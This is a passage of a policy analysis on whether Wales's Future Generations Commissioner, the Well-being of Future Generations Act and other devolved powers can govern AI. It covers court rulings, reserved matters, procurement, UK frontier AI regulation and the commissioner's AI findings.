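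### The Auditor General's examinations

The Auditor General has to examine every public body, so these examinations could find weak thinking about AI in a body the commissioner had never looked at. But their scope is narrow. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, and his officials told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that in practice they were "really only looking at how they are setting objectives", and asked for a wider and simpler duty.

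If a council adopts an objective to automate half its services, an auditor can ask whether it thought about the long term, involved residents and considered how to prevent problems. If the council can show that it did, the auditor has no ground under the Act to object that the software is unsafe. The audit ends in a report, which the Auditor General cannot use to make the council change course.

### Who is outside the duty

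Minnis's list of public bodies includes the organisations most likely to buy AI for Welsh public services, but not the companies that develop frontier models or build data centres. The duty also does not cover UK Government departments, including the one that runs the AI Security Institute, or regulators such as Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. Many decisions about AI are reserved matters in any case.

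A company that wants to build a data centre usually needs planning permission from a council, which is bound by the Act. But the commissioner has little say in individual applications. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales says on its website that the office cannot penalise public bodies or overturn decisions they have already taken, and is not an extra layer of appeal in planning. It tries instead to influence national planning policy, and acknowledges that such changes take time to affect individual decisions. So when Walker wanted a halt to AI data centres in November 2026, he could only ask for one (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*).

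### Reaching companies through contracts

However, public bodies can pass some of their obligations on to the companies they buy from. The Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023 strengthens this route. In a written answer to the Senedd (*WQ93022*, 2024), the Welsh Government cited the 2023 Act as an example of later legislation that builds on the Wales Act. The 2023 Act provides for public bodies to buy in a socially responsible way, with objectives that serve the well-being goals.

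A health board buying an AI agent could use its contract to demand safety test results, a full log of the agent's actions, prompt notice of any serious incident and the right to switch the agent off. A supplier that signed would owe these things to the board under ordinary contract law, even if the Act itself placed no duty on the supplier. The commissioner could recommend such terms in a review of how health boards buy technology, much as Howe reviewed procurement in general.

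The 2023 Act also gives health workers a say. Its social partnership duties require a public body carrying out sustainable development under the Wales Act to seek consensus or compromise with its recognised trade unions, or other staff representatives, on its well-being objectives and on strategic decisions about meeting them. If a board planned to hand much of its administration to AI agents, its staff could raise concerns before it decided. They would probably talk mostly about jobs, but they would also know best which tasks go wrong without a person watching.

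This route depends on the supplier wanting the business. Wales is a small customer for a frontier developer, which may offer only its standard terms. A contract also mostly governs what the supplier provides to the buyer, so a Welsh health board could negotiate strict controls on its own agent while the same company sold the underlying model to everyone else without them.

### What the courts have made of the duties

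People who think a public body has broken the Act can seek judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the body acted lawfully. They need the court's permission for a full hearing. None of the very few attempts to use the Act has received permission, according to Walker's written evidence to the Senedd committee (reported in Haines, 2025, *Future generations law 'lacks teeth and funding'*).

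The best-known attempt to enforce the Act in court concerned Cymer Afan Comprehensive School, which Neath Port Talbot council had decided to close. The claimant's lawyers argued that the council had breached the Act because losing the school would damage the community. Mrs Justice Lambert refused permission for judicial review in March 2019. According to the BBC's *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*, she found it unarguable that the Act imposed more than a "target duty" that was "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". A target duty requires a public body to aim at a result for people in general, and an individual usually cannot enforce it. The judge concluded that judicial review was not the right way to enforce such duties, which led the campaigners' barrister, Rhodri Williams QC, to call the Act "virtually useless".

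11KBW (2019), the chambers of the council's barristers, reported the day after the hearing that the court had assumed, in the claimant's favour, that she could bring a claim under the Act, and had refused permission because the council had complied with it. This is compatible with the earlier account, since a judge can doubt that a claim is possible and also find that it would fail. The BBC also reported the judge's finding that the council had complied. But if 11KBW described the reasoning correctly, the judge did not need the remark about vagueness to decide the case. A refusal of permission is weak authority anyway, which Howe gave as one reason for not intervening, along with her limited resources.

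The finding that the council had complied may matter more for AI than the famous remark. The judge held that closing the school was "not inconsistent" with the published well-being objectives, which the council had written for itself. A health board whose objectives included making better use of digital technology would easily pass that test when it bought an AI agent.

Other judges have also been unreceptive to arguments based on the Act. Stokes and Smyth, drawing on research from 2019, count three High Court judges in two cases who thought that judicial review could not enforce it. In June 2022 Mrs Justice Steyn refused permission to challenge the closure of a primary school in Powys. Powys County Council's *Llanfihangel Rhydithon C.P. School and Judicial Review* (2022) reports that she also rejected an argument that the council had breached its duty under the Act. The charity Food Sense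 Wales told the Senedd committee of failed attempts to use the Act against planning decisions on fast-food outlets.

Courts have made modest use of the Act as background. In *R (RhAG) v. Neath Port Talbot CBC* (2022), about another school plan, the judge mentioned the duty to set objectives towards the well-being goals among the legal instruments that promote the Welsh language. Some claimants now seem not to rely on the Act at all. When a pupil challenged the closure of her rural school in Carmarthenshire in 2026, none of the three grounds listed in Solicitors Journal's *ST v Carmarthenshire County Council* relied on it. The court refused permission in that case as well.

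Haydn Davies's 2016 article asks in its title whether the Act creates "Duties or Aspirations?", and Stokes and Smyth answer that it creates both. The duty to set and publish objectives is firm, because it is clear whether a body has published them. The duty to take account of the five ways of working is familiar to judges, who often check whether an official considered something the law required but do not usually decide how much weight it deserved. The duty to take "all reasonable steps" towards an objective leaves a body much more freedom, and a court would probably intervene only if the body acted irrationally. Stokes and Smyth suggest that flagrantly contradicting its own published statement might count as irrational.

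On this analysis, a council that bought an AI system without considering its long-term effects would be open to challenge. It could protect itself by considering those effects and recording that it had done so, even if it still bought the system. The Welsh Government seems content with this. The minister responsible told the committee that the lack of legally enforceable rights for individuals was an "intentional policy choice".

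### The M4 and the power of persuasion

Supporters of the Act often answer its critics by citing the M4 relief road, a planned £1.4 billion motorway around Newport that Howe had publicly opposed. In 2019 Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, decided not to build it. If a commissioner could help to stop such a large road without the power to block it, perhaps a commissioner's warning about AI could also influence ministers.

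The M4 decision is weaker evidence of the commissioner's influence than it looks. Howe was one of many opponents, and nobody can say whether Drakeford would have decided differently if she had not objected. The environmental economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd committee that Drakeford's decision letter cited the cost and the environmental damage but did not mention the Act. Jones wondered whether Drakeford left it out deliberately, because relying on it might have invited a judicial review. The Act may still have influenced the decision by making the environmental case harder to dismiss. Jones also found it hard to imagine Drakeford's government introducing a default 20mph speed limit without the Act.

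The decision also did not settle the matter. In October 2026, before an announcement on the motorway's future, Walker urged the new Welsh Government not to "take Wales backwards". Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* that Walker pointed to that summer's extreme heat and wildfires. When a government is persuaded to give up a project, a later government can still take a different view.

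There is still a serious case for relying on persuasion. Howe, Davidson and Crompton all told the committee that they preferred changing the culture of public bodies to stronger enforcement. The Welsh NHS Confederation feared that stricter rules would replace collaboration with mere compliance. Jones said the commissioners had told him that their only strong sanction was to "name and shame", and that they were reluctant to use it because bodies that feel audited start ticking boxes. Persuasion seems right for a council that is learning to plan further ahead and will make thousands of decisions that no commissioner could check. It is less convincing for frontier AI, where the harm might follow from a single release by a company that has no relationship with the commissioner to protect.

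Welsh ministers also have less power over frontier AI than they had over the M4. Drakeford could act on the warning by stopping the road himself, and he answered to voters in Newport, but no Welsh minister can stop a company abroad from training a model.

### A commissioner who can enforce

The Welsh Language Commissioner has stronger powers over AI than Walker, but only where AI affects the Welsh language. Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, described three types of Welsh commissioner to the Senedd committee. Regulators check compliance with legal standards, champions defend the rights of a particular group, and promoters encourage and advise. The Welsh Language Commissioner is a regulator, while Walker is a promoter, which he called the weakest type.

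More than 130 organisations must follow Welsh language standards, which are legal requirements about matters such as how they deliver services and make policy. In general, they must treat Welsh no less favourably than English. Under the Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011, the Welsh Language Commissioner can investigate a suspected failure, require an organisation to put it right, and impose a civil penalty of up to £5,000. That is a small sum for a health board, but a formal finding that the board has broken the law is harder to ignore than advice.

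The Welsh Language Commissioner's July 2025 statement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language*, treats an organisation's use of AI as part of its existing legal duty to comply. It encourages organisations to test AI systems in Welsh before using them, and warns that some providers switch off Welsh in models that can handle it well. The office also promises to regulate AI by "following a precautionary principle", which the drafters of the Wales Act left out. The statement's broader principles, which include monitoring privacy and considering AI's carbon footprint, are guidance and do not replace the standards.

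The Welsh Language Commissioner didn't need a new law about AI, because the standards apply to a service whatever technology delivers it. They are also specific enough to check: any Welsh speaker can ask a chatbot a question and see whether it replies properly. The Wales Act has no equivalent standard for safety, and one would be hard to write while experts still disagree about how to tell whether a frontier model is safe. So even if Walker had the Language Commissioner's powers, he would also need a rule that he could show someone had broken.

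### A health board and a developer abroad

Suppose the commissioner is worried about two AI systems. The first is an agent, built on a frontier model, that a Welsh health board has adopted to manage its waiting lists. It reads referrals, books appointments and messages patients, with access to their records. The second is a different model, released by a developer abroad, whose weak safeguards allow it to help people make a biological weapon.

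The commissioner can write to advise the health board immediately, and the board will probably reply because it will have to deal with the commissioner again. The commissioner can also write to the developer, but if the developer has no interest in the well-being goals, a public warning would be easier to justify than advice under section 19. The developer can ignore both the advice and the warning.

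If the health board's answer is unsatisfactory, the commissioner can open a section 20 review of how the board considered the long term. The board must hand over its risk assessment and its plans for supervising the agent. It might resist handing over the contract, arguing that the law of confidence protects the supplier's secrets. The most important evidence about the model's behaviour may be in the developer's files, which the board does not have. The commissioner has no power to demand those files from the company that supplied the agent, or to demand anything from the company that released the dangerous model.

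The commissioner might then recommend that staff approve any change to a patient's place on the list, and that the board practise running the service without the agent. The board could accept, or it could publish a response explaining that patients are already coming to harm on long waiting lists, that approving each change would slow everything down, and that it will check a sample of the agent's decisions instead. That response would be lawful and possibly sensible. If the agent also served Welsh speakers less well than English speakers, the Welsh Language Commissioner could order the board to fix that, but nobody in Cardiff could use the Wales Act to order it to fix the supervision.

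The commissioner can act on the dangerous model only through others. Welsh public bodies could refuse to buy from the developer, but this would cost it very little and leave the model available. The commissioner could urge the Welsh Ministers to press the UK Government to act. The commissioner could also review whether health boards had planned for an epidemic, because such planning is part of their work and affects their patients' future. If somebody used the model to start an epidemic, such a review might save many lives in Wales, but it would not make the attack less likely.

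## Which decisions about AI can be made in Wales?

Welsh institutions can decide where companies may build a data centre and whether a hospital uses an AI tool. Decisions about how companies train and release frontier models belong almost entirely to the UK Government and Parliament. Schedule 7A to the *Government of Wales Act 2006* lists the matters reserved to the UK Parliament, and the Senedd may legislate on anything not on the list, within some general limits.

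The list of reserved matters took effect in April 2018. None of its 200 paragraphs mentions artificial intelligence, but the Senedd still cannot legislate freely on AI, because people use it in many fields that the list does cover. Under the *Wales Bill* that became law in 2017, part of a Senedd Act has no legal force if it "relates to reserved matters" or, with narrow exceptions, if it applies outside Wales. To decide whether a Welsh law on AI relates to reserved matters, courts would look at the purpose of each provision, taking its effects into account.

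### The reserved subjects that AI touches

Several of the reserved subjects concern everyday uses of AI. They include "protection of personal data" and "employment rights and duties", so the Senedd could not give workers a general right to have a person review their employer's automated decisions about them. "Intellectual property" is also reserved, so Westminster decides whether developers may train models on Welsh authors' books without permission. Equal opportunities are reserved too, but an exception lets the Senedd add to the equality duties of Welsh public authorities as long as it does not modify the Equality Act 2010. The Senedd could therefore probably require every council, but not every employer, to test its software for bias.

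For data centres, the most important reserved subject is the "generation, transmission, distribution and supply of electricity". Wilkinson-Dix (2026), in *Data Centres, SMRs and the challenge for Plaid*, warns that each data centre given priority in the queue for a grid connection may delay a school, a hospital or new housing. Welsh ministers can object to the order of the queue but cannot change it. But the list reserves planning only for a few kinds of project, such as the largest power stations, most overhead power lines and some railways, and data centres are not among them.

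More of the reserved matters bear on catastrophic risk than on either of the other concerns. They include "national security", the control of biological and chemical weapons, "internet services", "electronic encryption", "product safety and liability", the safety of services supplied to consumers, and export controls, which governments use to restrict the sale of advanced chips. International relations are also reserved, so Wales could not negotiate a treaty on frontier AI. But the Senedd may implement international obligations, so it could pass laws to carry out such a treaty in Welsh hospitals.

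It is unclear whether the Senedd could require a licence to train a frontier model in Wales. The bill would relate to a reserved matter if its purpose were to stop models helping people make biological weapons or to protect people who use chatbots. But its sponsors might say that they wanted to stop a developer losing control of a model that was still inside the company and had not been sold. No reserved subject fits that purpose exactly. National security comes closest, and a court would probably find it broad enough. The UK Government could also block the bill if it had reasonable grounds to think the bill would harm national security. Even if the law survived, it would be of little practical use because the developer could train its model in England instead.

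### How the UK governs frontier AI

Westminster has the power to regulate frontier developers but has not yet passed a law to do so. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

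The institute's access to models already depends on diplomacy. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI reported that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US Government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026). The institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A regulator with a legal right to test such models would not have needed those talks, at least with companies that wanted to sell in Britain.

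A law might have provided that right. The Senedd Economy, Trade and Rural Affairs Committee's *AI and the Welsh Economy* (2025) noted that a UK bill requiring developers to submit models to the institute had been due by the end of 2024, but was then delayed until summer 2025 at the earliest. It had still not appeared on 6 December 2026, when the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

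Some evidence supports Reynolds's worry, but it suggests that the effect may be modest. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the European Union. Unlike the EU, the UK has no law on general-purpose models, so something else must explain its 7 per cent. If the EU's stricter rules account for the whole difference, they affected about one release in 25. But a company might react more strongly to a British law, because Britain is a smaller market.

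The UK government wants an international agreement first. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI systems and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, to be agreed during the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for the compact, including that developers report incidents quickly and that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. These aims are close to what the Commons committee wants, but the committee also wants the UK to start legislating.

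The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of November, is the closest thing to a frontier AI law. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to understand how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. Smith reads the amendment much more broadly and thinks Parliament has had too little time to examine it. On her reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, because a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model.

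If Smith is right, Wales may have a small part in regulating frontier AI. The Bill amends regulations from 2018 under which the Welsh Ministers already oversee the cyber security of hospitals and drinking water in Wales. Depending on how later regulations divide the new powers, the Ministers might be able to demand information from a company whose model runs in a Welsh hospital. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 also binds the Ministers, so the commissioner could ask whether they had considered the long term when using those powers.

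### What the devolved powers could do

The powers that Wales has today are better suited to some AI concerns than to others.

| Devolved power | Everyday use | Data centres | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Very little | Refuse a site, or set conditions on noise and design | Keep a training site out of Wales, though not out of England |
| Water and environmental permits | Nothing | Limit water taken from rivers and fumes from backup generators | Nothing |
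| Health | Test AI tools before use and keep staff in charge of them | Ask suppliers about their energy use | Prepare for epidemics and for weeks without computers |
| Education | Teach pupils to question what AI tells them, and retrain workers | Train local people for the technical jobs | Fund university research on AI safety |
| Economic support | Make grants depend on fair treatment of staff | Withhold grants, or ask for benefits to the community | Refuse to fund developers with poor safety records |
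| Public procurement | Require tests for bias and for quality in Welsh | Prefer suppliers that use less energy and water | Require safety evidence and incident reports for systems that public bodies buy |

Planning is the strongest of these powers, but it concerns land use. The House of Lords held in *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980) that a planning condition must serve a planning purpose and fairly relate to the development. A council can limit the noise from a data centre's cooling fans, but it would struggle to defend a condition that banned training models above a certain size. The danger from a frontier model does not depend on where its computers are, unlike the danger of an explosion at a chemical works, which planners consider when someone wants to build houses nearby.

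Welsh ministers could also make more use of planning. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026) found that Welsh planning policy, unlike policy in England and Scotland, does not explicitly mention data centres. Ministers could add them without a new law, since they write the policy. The UK Government has designated two AI Growth Zones in Wales, but a company that builds in one still needs planning permission under the Welsh system.

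Economic support is more flexible, because ministers can attach conditions to a grant that they could not impose by law. They have already tried a similar approach in defence, which is a reserved matter. Groves (2026), in *Welsh Government 'committed to international solidarity, respect for human rights'*, reports that in September the Welsh Government defended a new "ethical framework" for the defence sector against opposition fears that it would lead to job losses. Ministers could write a similar framework for AI that denied Welsh money to any developer that refused to let the AI Security Institute test its models. UK rules on subsidies would still apply, and a company that did not want a grant could ignore the framework.

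The Welsh language is the one subject on which the Senedd can place duties on almost anyone. The *Government of Wales Act 2006* allows it to impose functions relating to the language on any person other than a court, even in a reserved field. The Senedd could therefore in principle require a company that offers a chatbot in Wales to make it work in Welsh, though it has no such power over the chatbot's safety.

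### What Welsh politicians have done

Welsh politicians have treated AI mainly as an economic question. The Senedd's economy committee took 14 written responses and one day of oral evidence for its 2025 report. Its chair, Andrew RT Davies, wrote that "very limited thinking" had been done about what AI would mean for Wales. The committee made eight recommendations. Most were about helping businesses, identifying jobs at risk and teaching new skills. One asked ministers to address the energy and water use of any AI Growth Zones. None dealt with catastrophic risk, although the report mentioned the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons as background.

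Of the committee's recommendations, the one on procurement could do the most for safety. The committee asked ministers to consider how to include AI in their guidance on socially responsible buying under the 2023 procurement Act. Such guidance could give every health board the same contract terms on testing and incident reports, and a supplier would find it harder to refuse all the boards than to refuse one.

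The Senedd debated the report on 24 September 2025. *Wales at AI crossroads between promise and peril, Senedd warns* (Woods, 2025) reports that the Labour government of the time accepted all eight recommendations in full or in principle. Rebecca Evans, the economy secretary, called AI infrastructure a "necessary precondition for our future economy" and named bias, job losses and misinformation as risks. Hannah Blythyn, a Labour member, worried about software that monitors and manages workers. Davies came closest to raising catastrophic risk. He said that, depending on whom one asked, AI might be the "ultimate disaster" that would "replace us all", but he was describing the range of opinion and did not argue for that view.

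Adam Price of Plaid Cymru argued in the same debate that a technical revolution gives latecomers a brief chance to leap ahead, and that countries that miss it import somebody else's model. He has been the minister for enterprise, connectivity and energy since Plaid Cymru formed a government after the May 2026 election, and his policy has followed that argument. According to Senedd Research, he considers it crucial that Wales benefits from hosting data centres. Nation.Cymru's *Adam Price heads to Boston for AI and technology investment talks* (2026) reports that he went to Boston in October to meet AI and technology companies, among others, and seek investment.

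The new government has also agreed to give data and expertise to Cosine, a London company, so that its Lumen model handles Welsh better. Peters (2026), in *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again*, points out that a similar deal with OpenAI came two years earlier. The Cosine deal is a sensible use of devolved powers and serves the well-being goal for culture and language, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can control a frontier model.

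Plaid Cymru wants limits on the most powerful AI systems, but it has pursued them in Westminster. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that Lake, one of the party's MPs, planned to use a debate on 26 October to seek binding rules on these systems. He wanted the UK Government to restrict the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pursue an international agreement. Two weeks earlier, the party's minister in Cardiff had been seeking AI investment. The two aims are compatible, since most AI companies do not build the most powerful systems. But a Welsh minister who shared Lake's concern could address it in the conditions for Welsh grants without waiting for Westminster.

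### May the commissioner advise on reserved matters?

The commissioner may advise on reserved matters, even though no Welsh body can decide them. Schedule 7A limits what the Senedd can put into law and does not restrict what a Welsh official may say. The commissioner's power to advise public bodies has no exception for reserved subjects. The schedule also lets the Senedd set up and fund a devolved Welsh authority whose functions relate to reserved matters, but it does not give the Senedd a general power to give that authority new functions in a reserved field.

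Section 62 of the 2006 Act allows the Welsh Ministers to make "appropriate representations about any matter affecting Wales", which plainly includes reserved matters. Making representations is therefore something a public body does, so the commissioner can advise ministers on how to do it. Walker would be well within his role if he recommended that they press the UK Government to require frontier developers to report incidents.

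In practice, commissioners have worked on reserved subjects as well as devolved ones. Sophie Howe campaigned for a basic income, although social security is reserved, and in 2022 the Welsh Government began a pilot for young people leaving care. Walker's energy review covers how Welsh bodies plan for electricity, although its generation and supply are reserved. In both cases, Westminster largely controls the subject, but the commissioner found a part of it on which Welsh ministers could act.

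The same approach would probably work best for frontier AI. UK ministers already have plenty of advice, much of it from people who know more about the subject than a Welsh commissioner does. But the Welsh Ministers are responsible for a health service that depends on software from a few large suppliers. If the commissioner persuaded them to find out what would happen to Welsh patients if one of those systems failed, they could give UK ministers evidence that probably nobody in London has.

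## What has the commissioner's office said about AI since 2016?

A commissioner could lawfully have warned Welsh ministers about frontier AI at any time since 2016, but the office has mostly talked about other AI issues than dangerous models. It first discussed the jobs that machines might take, then fairness in public services, including discrimination, and people who lack digital skills. More recently it has discussed the environmental impact of data centres, including their carbon emissions.

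### Robots and the future of work

On its old website, the office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales used an example about work to explain the commissioner's role as guardian. It said that around 35 per cent of UK jobs might disappear because of robots, AI or computers, and asked what that would mean for "you, your children and your grandchildren". The passage probably dates from Sophie Howe's term, since the figure was widely quoted when she became commissioner in 2016.

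The number appears to come from two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), they and a group of machine-learning experts judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, used it to score 702 occupations in the United States, and estimated that 47 per cent of jobs there were at high risk. A year later they worked with the consultancy Deloitte on a British version, which gave 35 per cent over the next ten to twenty years.

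"High risk" in this research meant that the technology could probably do the job. Frey and Osborne did not forecast how many employers would use it, so "may disappear" goes further than they did. Estimates based on the separate tasks within a job are much lower. One, published by the Office for National Statistics in 2019, put 7.4 per cent of jobs in England at high risk. The example still suited its purpose of getting people to think about working lives that would last into the 2060s, but the difference between 7 and 35 per cent matters to a careers adviser.

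Howe made skills for the future one of her priorities. *Education Fit for the Future in Wales* (2019), which her office produced with the economist Calvin Jones, questioned whether exams at 16 prepared pupils for an economy changed by automation. *Inequality in a Future Wales* (2021), a joint project with Public Health Wales and Cardiff University, looked at who stood to lose most from changes in work, climate change and an ageing population. Howe also supported a basic income, and automation was one of the usual arguments for it.

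Her statutory Future Generations Report of May 2020 also dealt with skills. Derek Walker later told the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026) that the report came out just as COVID-19 arrived, when the world was "looking in a different direction".

A Welsh report from May 2020 could hardly have contained much about frontier AI, because OpenAI published its description of GPT-3, a forerunner of today's frontier models, only at the end of that month. But the idea of an AI catastrophe was already available. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, published two months earlier, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next century at about one in ten. Ord wrote as a philosopher concerned with future generations, so his subject was close to Howe's.

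In its work on automation, the commissioner's office treated AI as an outside force that would change the Welsh labour market, and proposed preparing people for it. That is a sensible approach to job losses, which schools and colleges can do something about, but it doesn't work for a danger that people could not adapt to once it had arrived.

### Digital skills in the new strategy

Walker took over in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and added AI to the office's plans. His strategy, Cymru Can ("Wales can"), has five missions: making the Act work, climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, and a well-being economy. He also chose areas of focus that cut across the missions. One was food and another was AI and digital technology.

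Walker was thinking mainly about the use of AI by Welsh services and the people who might miss out on it. *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), a summary of this part of the strategy on a website for public servants, lists possible improvements in healthcare, transport and education. It adds that organisations should adopt AI in a way that supports human rights, social well-being and fairness. Wales had a skills gap, too little infrastructure and, in some areas, too little data. Almost one person in five lacked basic digital skills.

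Apart from the remark about rights and fairness, these are reasons to worry that Wales will benefit too little from AI. A country short of skills, infrastructure and data needs more investment, which ministers have since pursued. That a fifth of the population lacks digital skills is a concern under the goal of a more equal Wales, and Welsh bodies have the powers to help them.

In November 2023, four months before that summary appeared, the UK Government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the most capable AI models. The signatories warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. From the first year of Walker's term, the commissioner's office could therefore have cited an official source for this concern rather than a philosopher's estimate.

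### An unprepared public sector

Walker made his formal finding on AI in April 2025, on the Act's tenth anniversary. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) makes seven findings on the well-being economy, the last of which is that public bodies in Wales are "not adequately prepared" for either the benefits or the risks of AI. The other six cover subjects such as the Real Living Wage, social enterprises and green jobs. Public bodies must take a Future Generations Report into account, so this finding has more legal weight than anything in a strategy.

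Walker lists several risks in the finding. AI systems can repeat or amplify discrimination, for instance against disabled people or Black, Asian and minority ethnic people, and can limit their access to services. They can also threaten privacy, and their data centres use a lot of energy, which causes carbon emissions. Walker adds that Wales TUC, the trade union body, was examining how AI might affect job security. He cites climate models that use AI to predict extreme weather as a benefit.

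Most of these risks come from everyday use, but the emissions are part of the physical footprint of data centres. The finding mentions carbon but not the water or land that data centres use. Nineteen months later, that footprint had become the main concern of Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. Nation.Cymru reported that Walker had called for a pause on approving new AI data centres until national guidance and safeguards existed.

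Walker relied on the Welsh Government's 2021 Future Trends Report for the general point that AI brings both opportunities and challenges. The report was a reasonable official source, but it was more than three years old and predated ChatGPT by almost a year. A statutory report published once each Senedd term will often be out of date on a technology that changes this quickly. Walker could have supplemented it with newer evidence of what AI models could do.

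His main evidence that the public sector was unprepared was that public bodies and Public Services Boards had not put AI into their well-being objectives. The office had analysed the bodies' objectives with the Institute of Welsh Affairs, so it was in a good position to know. It is less clear that the omission shows a lack of preparation. A well-being objective is supposed to be a long-term ambition, and a health board can aim to keep people well without mentioning software in that objective. It would be more worrying if AI were also missing from the steps the board planned to take, or from its list of major risks.

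The local boards also had an excuse, because they finished their research before most people had used a capable chatbot. Every five years they publish an assessment of well-being in their area, followed a year later by a plan. The latest assessments came out in 2022 and the plans in 2023. The next assessments are due in 2027, and if AI is missing from those, Walker will have a much better case.

Walker presents the absence of AI from public bodies' objectives as a sign of poor preparation, but it is also a practical problem for the two offices that oversee the Act. The commissioner's section 20 reviews and the Auditor General's examinations both start from a body's objectives, so they have less to examine if none of those objectives relates to AI.

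Walker credits a few organisations with making a start. The Centre for Digital Public Services, then a separate public body, hosted an AI steering group, and his staff were helping it to write guidance on AI and the Act. Estyn, the schools inspectorate, was beginning to look at what AI meant for learning. The centre's webinars for public servants give an idea of the level of this discussion. According to the Welsh Government, they covered the basics of AI, how to manage bias and what to consider when buying a system, with guests such as the Alan Turing Institute.

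Walker wanted public bodies to bring AI into their ordinary management. His three examples were procurement, where they could use AI to help monitor social value; climate adaptation, where they could use it to predict risks more accurately; and long-term workforce planning. The government's statutory guidance on the Act lists risk management among the seven corporate activities that most need to change. Walker did not choose it as an example, although it is where a hospital would normally consider what to do if an AI system failed or an attacker took it over.

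### One recommendation on AI

As a remedy, in Recommendation 33, Walker asks the Welsh Government to set up a commission on how AI affects digital infrastructure, public services and plans for the workforce. The commission would also give Wales a clear national direction for using AI ethically and responsibly.

Such a commission could have examined some aspects of catastrophic risk within its terms of reference. Digital infrastructure includes hospital systems and water networks that an AI-enabled attack might disable. The commission could also have asked how many Welsh services depend on the same few models, and what would happen if a supplier withdrew its model or lost control of it. But the recommendation does not include these questions, and the words "ethical and responsible AI deployment" suggest that Walker expected the commission to focus on how public bodies should use AI.

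Walker gave AI little prominence in the report. Of its 47 recommendations on his missions, food and the budget, only number 33 is about AI. Food has its own chapter and seven recommendations, which extend to the number of vegetable portions in a free school meal. In his foreword, Walker lists seven things that politicians should explain how they will do, such as reversing nature loss and fixing the food system. AI is not among them, or among the 11 calls to action near the front of the report.

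Recommendation 29, in the same chapter, does not mention AI but might do more about AI companies. In it, Walker proposed that every business receiving Welsh Government support should meet a standard set of commitments based on the Act, starting with accreditation as a Real Living Wage employer. Walker's reason was that the government had no consistent set of demands for businesses it helps, and this applies to data centre companies too. If ministers adopted the recommendation, they could add a commitment for AI developers, such as letting the AI Security Institute test their models before release.

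### The Government's answer

The Welsh Government did not set up the commission. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible for the Act, published a first response in July 2025. Hutt (2025) called the Future Generations Report "an essential accountability mechanism". Walker told the committee in February 2026 that "frankly" the response could have been stronger, and that Hutt had agreed to look at some of the answers again.

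In its revised table of replies, published in March 2026, the Welsh Government accepted or adopted many of the commissioner's recommendations, at least in principle, but answered "Not applicable" to recommendation 33. It explained that it had already formed a Strategic AI Advisory Group and had worked with the Workforce Partnership Council, which brings together ministers, unions and public employers, to write ethical guidelines on AI for public sector bodies.

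An advisory group differs from a commission that examines a subject and sets a national direction. The Welsh Government's terms of reference show that Rebecca Evans, then the economy secretary, chaired the group, so it advised the minister who was also trying to attract AI investment. Its other nine members included people from Microsoft, the insurer Admiral, the technology companies Kainos and CGI, Wales TUC and the Tony Blair Institute, as well as Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London, who brought expertise in responsible AI. The members were well placed to advise on adopting AI, and a few could explain well why an adoption might go wrong, but none of the nine represented an organisation whose main job is to study the dangers of frontier models.

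The guidelines are about the workplace. They seem to be the ones that Jack Sargeant, the minister for social partnership, launched with a promise of "fairness, job security and workforce development". Sargeant also said in the Welsh Government's announcement that human oversight would underpin the use of AI in public services. AI safety researchers also use the phrase "human oversight", but for a harder problem. In a council office, it usually means that a manager, not the software, makes the final decision about a member of staff. For an AI agent, it means that somebody can tell what the agent is doing and stop it in time, an ability that the AI Security Institute found to be weakening in 2026. A public body could follow the guidelines and still have an overseer who sees only what the agent reports.

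Ministers cite the Act when they promote their own plans for AI. The impact assessment for the Welsh Government's *AI plan for Wales* describes Wales as the first country to legislate for long-term well-being, and concludes that this "makes our approach to AI unique". It adds that every decision on developing or adopting AI must take account of more than the immediate benefits. The plan has four themes: economic growth, education, fair delivery, and "excellence and trust". The last includes the "safe, transparent, and effective adoption" of AI in public services, where "safe" refers to how Welsh services adopt the technology. The government had already turned down an inquiry into AI's long-term effects, though its claim to a unique approach would lead readers to expect it to welcome one.

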